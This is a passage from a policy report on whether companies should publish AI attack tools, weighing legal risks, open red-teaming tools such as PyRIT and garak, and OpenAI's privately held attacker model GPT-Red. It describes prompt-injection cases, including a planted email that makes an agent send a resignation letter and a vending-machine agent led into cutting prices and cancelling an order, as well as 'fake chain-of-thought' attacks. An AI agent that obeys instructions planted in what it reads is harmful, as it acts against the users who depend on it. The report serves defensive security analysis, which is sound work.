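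The refusal left AI researchers without an explicit exemption, but a company lawyer may find the reason for it fairly reassuring, because it suggests that much of their work doesn't need one. A court could disagree. An exemption would have done little for publishers anyway, because these exemptions cover breaking a digital lock but not supplying the tool to do it. The DMCA does have a permanent exception for security testing that extends to tools, but it requires the system owner's permission for the testing, and the makers of the competing chatbots never gave Larkfield theirs. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

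### Export controls on intrusion software

American export rules have covered some hacking tools since March 2022. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send abroad software that generates, controls or delivers "intrusion software". The rules define this as software specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or modify data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carries out outside instructions.

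A jailbreak tool fits this definition poorly. The regulations explain protective countermeasures with examples such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer. A model's learned tendency to refuse is different, and an answer about a forbidden subject isn't obviously data taken from a computer. A prompt injection that makes an agent run an outsider's commands fits better. Most jailbreak tools therefore probably fall outside the controls, while some code for attacking agents might fall inside. A company that wants to be sure can ask the department for a formal classification, but it has to wait for a reply.

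The question often doesn't matter, because the regulations generally exclude published software. Code counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on a public website is enough. Some encryption software must meet extra conditions. A company can face a civil penalty for an accidental unlicensed export, but criminal penalties require wilfulness.

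Under American export rules, gated release does not count as publication. If Larkfield sends its attacker model only to vetted researchers, any transfers to researchers in other countries are exports, and the lawyers must work out whether the model is on the control list. A licence exception covers many exports of cybersecurity tools, but not to every country or government user. The export rules therefore make it legally simpler to give the code to everyone, although a British prosecutor would view release to vetted researchers more favourably.

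### Terms of service and bug bounties

Contracts are a more ordinary problem, and Larkfield has probably already broken some. AI developers' terms commonly forbid users from getting around safety measures. OpenAI's terms of use do so in general language, while Anthropic's usage policy names jailbreaking and prompt injection but allows them with the company's prior authorisation. A breach of contract doesn't require criminal intent, so an engineer who ran the tests to make chatbots safer has still broken the terms.

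These terms bind the account holder, so publishing the tool may not itself breach them, but it may prove that a breach happened. If Larkfield's file lists which prompts worked on which competitor's chatbot, the competitor can see that Larkfield tested its chatbot and may check its logs for the account Larkfield used.

The competitor would probably close the account before considering a lawsuit. A hobbyist could open another in a few minutes with a new email address, but Larkfield could lose a service that other parts of the company depend on, and an academic could lose the means to finish a study. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen described one such case in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). After Southen, a film artist, got the image generator Midjourney to produce pictures very like scenes from well-known films, the company banned Southen's account and the new ones Southen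 opened.

In a bug bounty programme, a company gives outsiders permission to look for weaknesses and pays them for reporting what they find, usually on condition that they keep the details confidential. When OpenAI launched its general programme in 2023, it asked participants not to disclose details until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Its 2025 bounty for jailbreaks that could get biological-weapons information out of ChatGPT's agent was stricter, requiring participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies and their findings.

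OpenAI had an obvious reason for that agreement, since posting a working jailbreak for such information is dangerous. But it also stops participants from publishing harmless parts of the method without permission. If anyone on Larkfield's team has taken part in such a programme, the lawyers need to know which of the 2,000 prompts came from it. Removing those prompts may not be enough if the team also trained the attacker model on them.

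### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed a way around these obstacles in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI developers for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow stated rules. The legal one would stop a company from suing over good-faith safety research that followed its disclosure rules, and the technical one would stop it from suspending the researchers' accounts.

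The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's prompts look just like an attacker's. The paper suggests that developers could let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either way, developers would have to leave accounts open while those accounts produced material that their filters are meant to block, and criminals would certainly try to pass as researchers.

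Developers have adopted the legal half more readily. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise in their disclosure policies not to take legal action against security researchers who follow the rules, but that promise alone does not stop them from closing a researcher's account. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and relax conflicting terms of service. HackerOne adopted it for its own products. It is less clear how many large model developers have done so, and the safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company controls.

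Even a full set of such promises would leave Larkfield's lawyers with questions, because the promises protect people who test a system and report what they find. A company that publishes the testing tool would still have to ask whether the promises cover the release, and they certainly wouldn't cover a stranger who downloads the tool and attacks something with it.

### Larkfield's risks in order

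Suppose Larkfield is an American company with staff in London and Berlin. Its lawyers might rank the risks roughly as follows, starting with the one most likely to cause serious trouble.

| Risk | What creates it | How serious it is for Larkfield | What an anonymous publisher faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract and lost accounts | Past tests on competitors' chatbots; prompts found under a bounty | Likely if competitors notice | Loss of a disposable account |
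| Lawsuit by a competitor | The same tests, or prompts aimed at a named product | Unlikely but expensive | A claim only if the competitor can identify the person |
| British or German tool offence | Publishing code or prompts for stealing data through agents | Unlikely, but named employees could face prison | The same offence, with a smaller chance of being caught |
| US prosecution for hacking | Tests that reached other people's accounts or data | Very unlikely for tests from ordinary accounts | The same offence, if investigators can find the person |
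| US export controls | A gated release to people abroad | Low, and close to nil for an open release | Little, if the code is on a public website |

The first risk is a real legal one, and it comes mostly from what the team did before it asked to publish. Larkfield can reduce it without giving up the release. The team could rerun its tests on its own chatbot and on open-weight models whose licences allow it, and leave out the results from competitors' models. It could also ask the competitors for permission, though they might refuse.

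Most of the other risks involve open questions. Nobody can tell Larkfield exactly when a British jury would find that it believed misuse was likely, or whether an American court would treat a refusal as a technical lock. A lawyer can write a careful opinion and accept some risk, or she can recommend waiting for the British bill, the German reform or the next copyright decision. If she approves a release that ends up in court, everyone at Larkfield will know she advised it, whereas the defenders who never got the tool are unlikely to complain to her. Waiting is therefore the easier advice to give, even when the chance of a prosecution is tiny.

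Other companies' lawyers have evidently accepted some of this risk. Microsoft's release of PyRIT is a useful precedent for releasing Larkfield's testing framework, but a weaker one for releasing its attacker model or prompts that still work on a competitor's product.

An anonymous publisher is subject to the same criminal laws and may well have broken the same contracts. Those laws and contracts are easier to enforce against Larkfield, which has a registered address, enough money to be worth suing, and employees whose names appear in the project's history. Someone who posts a jailbreak tool under a false name has no legal department to ask, and a competitor that wants to sue must first find out who the person is and which country's courts have jurisdiction.

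## The case for publishing attack tools by default

Some security researchers and companies think attack code should be public unless someone can give a good reason to withhold it. Under that default, a reviewer who wanted to withhold Larkfield's code for one jailbreak method would have to show that attackers would gain more from it than defenders would, and the engineers wouldn't have to prove that it's safe to release. If nobody knows how long attackers would need to rebuild the code, the reviewer can't show this, so the company publishes it.

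### What defenders could do with the code

The most practical argument is that defenders need to run an attack to test a system against it. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a team that has built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model. The company's security staff ask whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks, a term the team has to look up. The team wants to test the model straight away, on hardware it already owns. A research paper about a new jailbreak would be of little use to these developers, but they can download garak, a free scanner that NVIDIA maintains, and run a first test.

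The Open Secure AI Alliance makes the same argument on behalf of much larger organisations. NVIDIA and other technology companies launched it in July 2026 to develop and share open security tools for AI, and it had more than 120 members by early August. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls on companies and governments to invest in shared attack simulators and red-teaming tools, as earlier generations invested in open-source software. It concedes that people can misuse open models, but argues that closed ones carry the same risk and that "secrecy alone" doesn't make anyone safe.

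Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but they blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish attackers from defenders. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

The example is better evidence for open models than for open attack code, because Hugging Face needed a model that would examine malicious material, not a tool for jailbreaking one. But it shows that a restriction aimed at attackers can stop a defender during an emergency. A gated release could have the same effect if a company under attack had to wait a week for approval.

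Other members make a broader case. Chris Wright, the chief technology officer of Red Hat, a business-software company, argues that open tools keep important defensive knowledge from ending up "locked behind proprietary walls". Elastic, which sells search and security software, argues that relying only on proprietary threat intelligence slows defenders down, and that "every barrier is a liability" when attackers use AI. Elastic's reasoning clearly supports sharing information about attacks that are already happening. It is harder to apply to Larkfield's jailbreak method, because as far as anyone knows no attacker has used it, and publishing it might start the attacks.

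Even the alliance doesn't want to publish everything. In August 2026, some of its members helped draft guidelines for sharing information about AI security incidents. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, the proposal is to confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, inform the people affected, and publish recommendations based on the evidence.

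### Comparing products and exposing weak ones

Supporters also argue that shared tools make test results comparable. If Larkfield announces that only 2% of attacks succeed against its chatbot, a customer who hasn't seen the attacks can't tell whether the chatbot is strong or the attacks are weak. If Larkfield and its competitors all ran the same public tool, the customer could at least compare their chatbots. Munoz and Minnich (2024) introduced Microsoft's PyRIT to researchers. They designed it to work with any model or platform, partly because they found few tools based on practical experience of red teaming generative AI.

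Sharing a tool doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Microsoft warns that a generative AI system can respond differently to the same input, so a tester has to repeat an attack before drawing conclusions from it. The tool itself can also change. In June 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent changed how its AI-Infra-Guard calculates security scores, according to the project's page, Tencent's *A.I.G*, so a chatbot's score from May may not be comparable with a competitor's from July. But if the tool is public, the customer can usually find out which version each company used and run both tests again, rather than take the company's word for it as she would have to with a private tool.

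A related argument is that secrecy protects weak products. A developer whose chatbot fails a test has a reason to keep the test private. If it does, customers will learn of the weakness only after something goes wrong. A public test lets customers check before they buy, and their questions may lead the developer to fix the problem sooner.

The same test would also show attackers where the chatbot is weak. Supporters tend to assume that capable attackers would find the weakness anyway, but that depends on how quickly people can rebuild an attack without the code. The assumption may hold for state agencies but not for hobbyists.

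### Carlini and the reported rules at DeepMind

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, thinks that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) argued that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default". Nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, and no organisation will work it out alone, so researchers at different companies need to learn from one another.

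Carlini accepts that companies will keep some things to themselves. Carlini says Anthropic keeps its work on training the best models and designing products private, but treats safety as research and publishes it. This distinction would help Larkfield with its patentable ideas and trade secrets, but less with the jailbreak tool, which is safety research and also works against other companies' products.

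According to Carlini, DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs, and getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, though Carlini's colleagues and immediate managers had been supportive. Readers might not have noticed, because Carlini's papers kept appearing, but Carlini attributed this solely to being willing to force them through "regardless of what the rules say". If so, the number of published papers would understate how much research the process held back, especially from junior researchers with less freedom to ignore it.

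Carlini's account is limited evidence about attack code because it concerns papers, not software. It also gives only one side of the dispute. Carlini sent colleagues a longer document suggesting improvements to the process but chose not to publish the details of the complaints, so outsiders can't judge whether DeepMind had good reasons for any particular delay. Carlini was joining Anthropic, a competitor, though with some caution, and advised readers never to trust a company completely. Carlini also admitted to receiving special treatment from Anthropic and didn't know whether other researchers would get the same assurances.

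Four weeks later the Financial Times published the seven DeepMind scientists' accounts of stricter vetting. They described measures including a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, as summarised in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Two people quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) said researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

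Carlini and the Financial Times both reported that publishing had become harder, but their accounts may not be independent, since the seven scientists were anonymous and some may have worked with Carlini. The accounts also differ in emphasis. The Financial Times mostly described efforts to protect Google's lead in AI, and an embargo on a new way of training models would do little harm to anyone trying to secure a chatbot.

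The dispute most relevant to attack tools is over a paper about flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which DeepMind reportedly blocked to avoid looking hostile. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied by citing its policy on responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated disclosure. Both accounts could describe the same event if researchers took as a refusal what managers meant as a delay until OpenAI fixed the problem. Only the paper's history inside the company could settle the question, and that isn't public.

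DeepMind researchers had published such work before. In 2023 they and several universities released a paper showing that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training data from language models, including ChatGPT. 404 Media reported that one ChatGPT reply contained a real person's email address and phone number. So DeepMind had no lasting ban on papers that embarrassed OpenAI, but this doesn't establish what happened to a later paper. DeepMind also said it was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research.

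### The Microsoft engineer who deleted a post

A dispute between Microsoft and Shane Jones, one of its software engineering managers, involved even less technical detail. In December 2023 Jones found what he believed was a way around some of the safety filters of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft also used in its own products. He reported it through Microsoft's internal security system. Microsoft replied, in a message GeekWire printed, that the problem didn't seem to affect its own network or user accounts. It suggested he contact OpenAI and closed the case.

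Jones contacted OpenAI but says he heard nothing back. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and told his managers about it. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) writes that his manager then told him the legal department had demanded that he delete the post, which he reluctantly did. The manager said an explanation would follow by email, but Jones says he never received one despite asking repeatedly.

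Microsoft replied that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said that he should have used its internal reporting channels before going public, although he had done so two weeks earlier. OpenAI likewise said that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. In the statements GeekWire quotes, neither company addresses the demand to delete the post.

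Jones's account is better evidence than an anonymous one because he gave his name, but he knew of the lawyers' demand only through his manager. The lawyers' reasons remain unknown. They may have wanted to protect Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, or worried about an employee publicly calling a partner's product dangerous when Microsoft's own tests contradicted that claim.

The post disclosed only that a weakness existed and that it allowed people to create violent images. It contained no attack code, prompts or description of the method. Lawyers worried about helping attackers would have had little reason to object to it. Supporters of publication see this as a warning that a company may cite safety when its real concern is embarrassment, though Microsoft gave Jones no reason.

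The case also illustrates the argument that defenders need tools they can run. Jones said the filters failed, two companies said they didn't, and nobody else could check. A small set of tests, shared with an independent laboratory, might have settled the dispute quickly. The results could also have differed between products. Jones later told the Associated Press that people who made images through ChatGPT wouldn't get the same harmful results as users of Microsoft's tool, according to Fortune (2024). A company that builds on someone else's model therefore needs to test its own product, because the developer's product may have protections that the company's product lacks.

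### PyRIT and Counterfit

The week Jones deleted his letter, Microsoft was preparing to publish a tool for attacking AI systems. *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects, dates the tool's GitHub repository to 12 December 2023, ten weeks before Microsoft announced the release in February 2024.

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI red team wrote while testing generative systems. The team already had an older framework, Counterfit, but found that it didn't suit systems that write text and behave unpredictably. The team added features to the new scripts as it needed them. Microsoft published the result because it believed that sharing red-teaming resources benefits the whole industry.

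Microsoft hasn't said how long its reviewers took, so the two years between the first scripts and the release can't all be attributed to review. For much of that time there may have been nothing worth publishing, since a few scripts written for one test are rarely much use to strangers. Even the final ten weeks could have gone on documentation, bug fixes and the Christmas holidays.

PyRIT has gained many attack techniques since its first release. Version 1.0.0, released in July 2026, included techniques that Microsoft's developers had adapted from NVIDIA's garak, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. This is a modest example of what supporters hope for, because Microsoft's team could build on NVIDIA's work without reinventing it or negotiating a licence. PyRIT had about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, including automatic downloads by other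 software. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded it were attackers.

### garak, AI-Infra-Guard and Promptfoo

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a tool that combines fixed tests with others that adapt to the model's replies. It covers jailbreaks and prompt injection as well as less hostile problems, such as invented facts. NVIDIA compares garak to nmap, a program that administrators use to find open ports on their own networks and intruders use on other people's. garak's documentation describes a test in which a small attacker model, a version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 trained on successful attacks, writes new attacks in response to the target's replies. garak therefore contains a framework, attack code, payloads and an attacker model. According to NVIDIA's *garak*, the project aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line", a reference to organisations that can't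 afford to secure themselves properly.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard runs an even wider range of checks. It scans a company's AI software for known security flaws, examines the add-ons that agents use, and tests models with collections of jailbreak prompts and several methods of attack. *Time for an AI Health Check* (2025), from Tencent's security laboratory, argues that companies need to attack their own systems because the usual defences are unreliable. It likens the filter that checks a chatbot's messages, normally a small, cheap model, to a primary-school pupil supervising a doctoral student. It also counts more than 700 research papers on jailbreaks by July 2025, which would be far too many for an ordinary company to read and reproduce the attacks from.

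AI-Infra-Guard, for example, has grown since its release. Its developers added 35 new ways of attacking a model in two updates, four weeks apart, in May and June 2026. Outsiders can also submit collections of jailbreak prompts for inclusion. Tencent hasn't said whether anybody reviews such additions for misuse. A reviewer who approved the first version would have known little about what the tool contains now.

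Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the small company behind Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test their AI applications. They soon found that concerns about security and safety were the main reason large companies weren't launching such applications. By the time OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

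The sale of Promptfoo gave OpenAI control of a widely used tool for testing AI models, including OpenAI's own. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting other companies' models. So far OpenAI seems to have kept the first promise. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found that new versions were still being published in late October, seven months after the announcement. The open-source edition was free for up to 10,000 test attacks a month. If OpenAI stopped maintaining the tool, other developers could continue from the last public version, because the licence allows anyone to copy and change the code.

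The table compares the four current tools. Licences and release dates are those that Agent Security Index read from GitHub on 9 November 2026.

| Tool | What the release contains | Licence | Latest release in 2026 | How it can help its owner's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Framework, attack code, public jailbreak prompts | MIT | 4 September | Microsoft sells a testing service built on it |
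| garak (NVIDIA) | Framework, attack code, payloads, a small attacker model | Apache 2.0 | 16 October | More companies may feel safe running open models on NVIDIA's chips |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Framework, attack code, jailbreak prompts, scanners for ordinary software flaws | Apache 2.0 | 5 November | Attention for Tencent's laboratory; an invitation-only Pro version |
| Promptfoo (OpenAI) | Framework with ready-made attack tests | MIT | 25 October | OpenAI is adding the technology to its platform for business agents |

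Both licences allow almost any use of the code, including commercial use. All four tools include attacks as well as a framework. The attacks are probably a mix of old and newer methods, but of the four owners, only Microsoft has said that its first release used jailbreaks that were already public. The tools are therefore good precedents for releasing Larkfield's testing framework and perhaps its code for one method, but they do little to support releasing 2,000 prompts that still work. garak is a precedent for releasing an attacker model, but a weak one if Larkfield's model is much more capable than GPT-2.

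### Whether companies publish only when it pays

A sceptic could object that these companies aren't following a principle and publish attack tools only when doing so brings in customers or recruits.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim about customers. Fourteen months after releasing PyRIT, Microsoft built it into Azure, its cloud business. The service runs PyRIT's attacks against a customer's AI system, and Microsoft charges for evaluating the results, according to its *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025). A language model that Microsoft trained for the purpose generates the attacks, so customers can use it through the service without downloading it. Promptfoo's free tool helped the company raise $23.6 million from investors before OpenAI bought it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI is putting Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want AI "coworkers".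 Tencent gives contributors to AI-Infra-Guard priority for its Pro version.

Many of the alliance's members have commercial interests too, since they sell open-source software, security products or the hardware that open models run on. NVIDIA's list of founding partners doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which keep their best models closed and might well disagree with the alliance about what openness requires.

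The evidence on recruits is weaker. Fortune's Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where technical staff work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

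Some researchers may have left DeepMind over limits on publishing, but staff there gave Fortune several other explanations for the departures, including large cash offers from competitors, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Many of those who left went to Meta and OpenAI, and neither is an obvious choice for someone who mainly wants to publish. Carlini's departure is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over publication. Even one such case can matter to a company that wants to hire the few people who are very good at breaking AI systems.

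Supporters can reply that the motive makes no difference to the defender. The team in Aracan's guide can test its chatbot with garak whether NVIDIA released the tool out of generosity or to sell more chips. A business interest may also help by paying for maintenance, since an attack tool that nobody updates soon contains only old jailbreaks. All four tools in the table had new versions between September and November 2026, while AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, had its last release in October 2025. Governments can also pay for maintenance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, released a new version of its testing software, Inspect, on 7 November.

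The reply is less convincing on the question of which tools companies choose to publish. If business interests guide the decision, companies should readily release general frameworks and well-known attacks, which attract users and don't embarrass any particular company, but be much more reluctant to release a new attack that works on their own product or a partner's. The available evidence fits this pattern fairly well. Jones says Microsoft's lawyers made him delete a letter criticising a partner, and ten weeks later the company published PyRIT. DeepMind's scientists reported trouble with papers that made Gemini, Google's own model, look bad beside its competitors. However, neither dispute was about attack code, and reviewers concerned only with public safety would also approve a framework sooner than a new attack.

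A policy of publishing by default would therefore make the most difference to code that a company would prefer to keep private. Larkfield's 2,000 prompts worked against its own chatbot as well as its competitors', and the method behind them may still work. Publishing the framework would win the company some goodwill and perhaps a few customers, but releasing the code for the method would let every customer see Larkfield's chatbot fail. The manager who has to approve the release may well be responsible for that chatbot.

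## The case for keeping attack tools inside or releasing only parts

Some developers and researchers argue that certain attack tools help attackers more than defenders, and that a company should keep those tools, or their most dangerous parts, to itself. The company can still use them to fix its own models. It can also publish them later if the danger turns out to be small, but once it publishes, it can't take back the copies that people have downloaded. The manager responsible for Larkfield's chatbot may therefore have a better reason than embarrassment for keeping the code private.

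Delaying a tool's release can also do permanent harm. If an attacker steals a customer's emails through a weakness that Larkfield's tool would have found, publishing the tool afterwards won't get the emails back. Keeping a tool private is safer only if attackers would have done more damage with it than defenders would have used it to prevent.

### The developer's head start

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains why a developer might want to attack its own product before anyone else can. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and OpenAI trained another model to find prompt injections that work on the agent. Unlike outside attackers, OpenAI can read the agent's private reasoning, which is hidden from users, and knows how the defences work. It also has far more computing power than most attackers. When the attacking model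 finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and sends the improved version to every Atlas user.

In one test, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas and then showed the attack to the public. If OpenAI had published the attacker model at the start, criminals could have begun looking for similar attacks on the same day as its engineers.

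But a head start is only useful if the developer eventually makes progress. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, just as nobody has fully solved online scams, so a company that promised to release its attacker model once the problem was fixed might never release it.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much stronger attacker model. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it on the scale of its largest post-training runs. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run.

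GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing. In each round, a defending model gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red can change only a small part of what the defender reads, such as one search result. It can test drafts on the defender and use the responses to revise them before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works without breaking the rules. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

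In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with multiple defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to study each target.

In OpenAI's own copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red's ability to practise on the target probably explains part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and considerably better when it could test drafts first. On a separate set of ten tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. Keeping GPT-Red private may therefore do little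 to protect weak systems, which an attacker could break with an ordinary model and a testing loop. It should do more to protect systems that are well defended.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product, an AI agent that an outside company, Andon Labs, uses to manage a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the story.

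OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of that model called GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that users type in themselves.

The results for instructions hidden in outside material were good but less striking. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI also ran harder tests, using kinds of task that GPT-5.6 hadn't trained on and the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, which had been left out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the failures may be scoring mistakes, but a customer who has read only the 0.05% figure would probably expect a much safer agent.

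OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys to keep the system's "malicious capabilities" away from "adversarial actors". Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it, a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's announcement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that GPT-Red isn't a product and that OpenAI will not release it.

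GPT-Red is the clearest example of a company announcing that it will keep an attacker model to itself, but it is not evidence that reviewers stopped a release. No published account attributes OpenAI's decision to an open-source review. OpenAI's post and paper don't mention one, and it is quite possible that nobody at the company ever asked to release the model.

### Who benefits from a private attacker

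People who use GPT-5.6 benefit from GPT-Red without doing anything. That includes small companies that build products on GPT-5.6 and could never have run an attacker model of that size. A hardened model may well be more useful to them than an attack tool.

Other developers and their customers get much less. The team in Aracan's guide can test its chatbot with garak but not with GPT-Red. A large competitor could copy the training method from OpenAI's paper, but it would have to spend as much as it does on one of its biggest training runs, which a university or small developer couldn't afford.

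Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's results, because nobody else can run GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 to check the 0.05% figure, or against a competitor's model to see which model is stronger. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the results "very promising", according to SiliconANGLE, but she was commenting on OpenAI's figures, not on a test her centre had run. Two of OpenAI's tests did use attacks that outsiders had written, including those from the contest. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the contest attacks, but these were written for older models, which makes them an easier test than new attacks.

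OpenAI lets some outsiders test its products. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product, and later red-teamed the released version. Such a test can find weaknesses that OpenAI missed, but it doesn't let customers compare OpenAI's agent with other companies' agents. The center's testing of ChatGPT Agent also didn't cover GPT-5.6 or GPT-Red.

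OpenAI did publish some of GPT-Red's attacks. The paper includes examples of a type called "fake chain-of-thought", in which planted text passes for the target model's own reasoning. More than 95% of these attacks worked on GPT-5.1, but fewer than 10% work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallace and colleagues write that attacks of this type work reliably on a wide range of models, so publishing them may have exposed developers who had no GPT-Red to train against, though it may also have warned them. The announcement doesn't mention whether OpenAI told other developers first.

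### Whether withholding is also good for business

A company that keeps its best attacker model private can sell a safer product than its competitors and describe its secrecy as responsible. In its announcement, OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol as its most robust model yet against prompt injection, weeks after releasing it as a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. Carlini, by contrast, thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage.

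OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-Red private, which its announcement didn't mention. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so publishing its files would have given competitors a modified copy of what was then OpenAI's best model. A company that sells access to its models would be very unlikely to do that, even if GPT-Red were harmless.

That explains why OpenAI didn't release GPT-Red for anyone to download, but not why it didn't offer restricted access. OpenAI could run GPT-Red on its own computers and let other developers' security teams test their own models with it, without giving anybody the files. It has since done something similar with a different model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, introduced a model that finds exploitable flaws in software. Organisations can apply to use it through a trusted-access programme. One might expect a company concerned only with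 public safety to have offered GPT-Red to other developers in the same way, although vetting them would have cost money and an approved user could still have misused it.

On the other hand, a company concerned only with its lead would be unlikely to publish a detailed description of the training method. Competitors can now copy the rewards, the use of many defenders and the way OpenAI turned ordinary tasks into attack scenarios. But publishing also brought OpenAI attention and perhaps recruits, so it doesn't prove generosity. OpenAI most likely had both safety and business reasons to keep the model private, and never had to choose between the two.

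Anthropic faced a similar charge in April 2026, when it restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread about whether the discussion of the model was hype or marketing. Commenters compared it to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first withheld, citing safety. GPT-2 is an awkward example for supporters of withholding, because researchers soon published similar models.

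A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, organisations with access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. That figure comes from the company that sells the model, but it is hard to explain as marketing alone. A reviewer at Larkfield has to judge whether a tool is dangerous by what it lets people do, not by who would profit from keeping it private.

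### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

The arguments over GPT-2 led to a careful case for caution in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed the case for openness from software security without checking whether it fits AI. They asked whether a given publication would help people who want to misuse a technology more than it would help people trying to stop them.

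How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. State agencies with good researchers may gain little because they could have made the discovery themselves. People with no technical skill may gain nothing because they can't apply it. The people who gain most can use the work but couldn't have come up with it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing easy-to-use code extends that zone to less skilled people.

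Publication helps defenders only if it leads to a fix. It helps more if many people will work on the problem, an effective fix exists, and the fix is easy to distribute. Ordinary software usually meets all of these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

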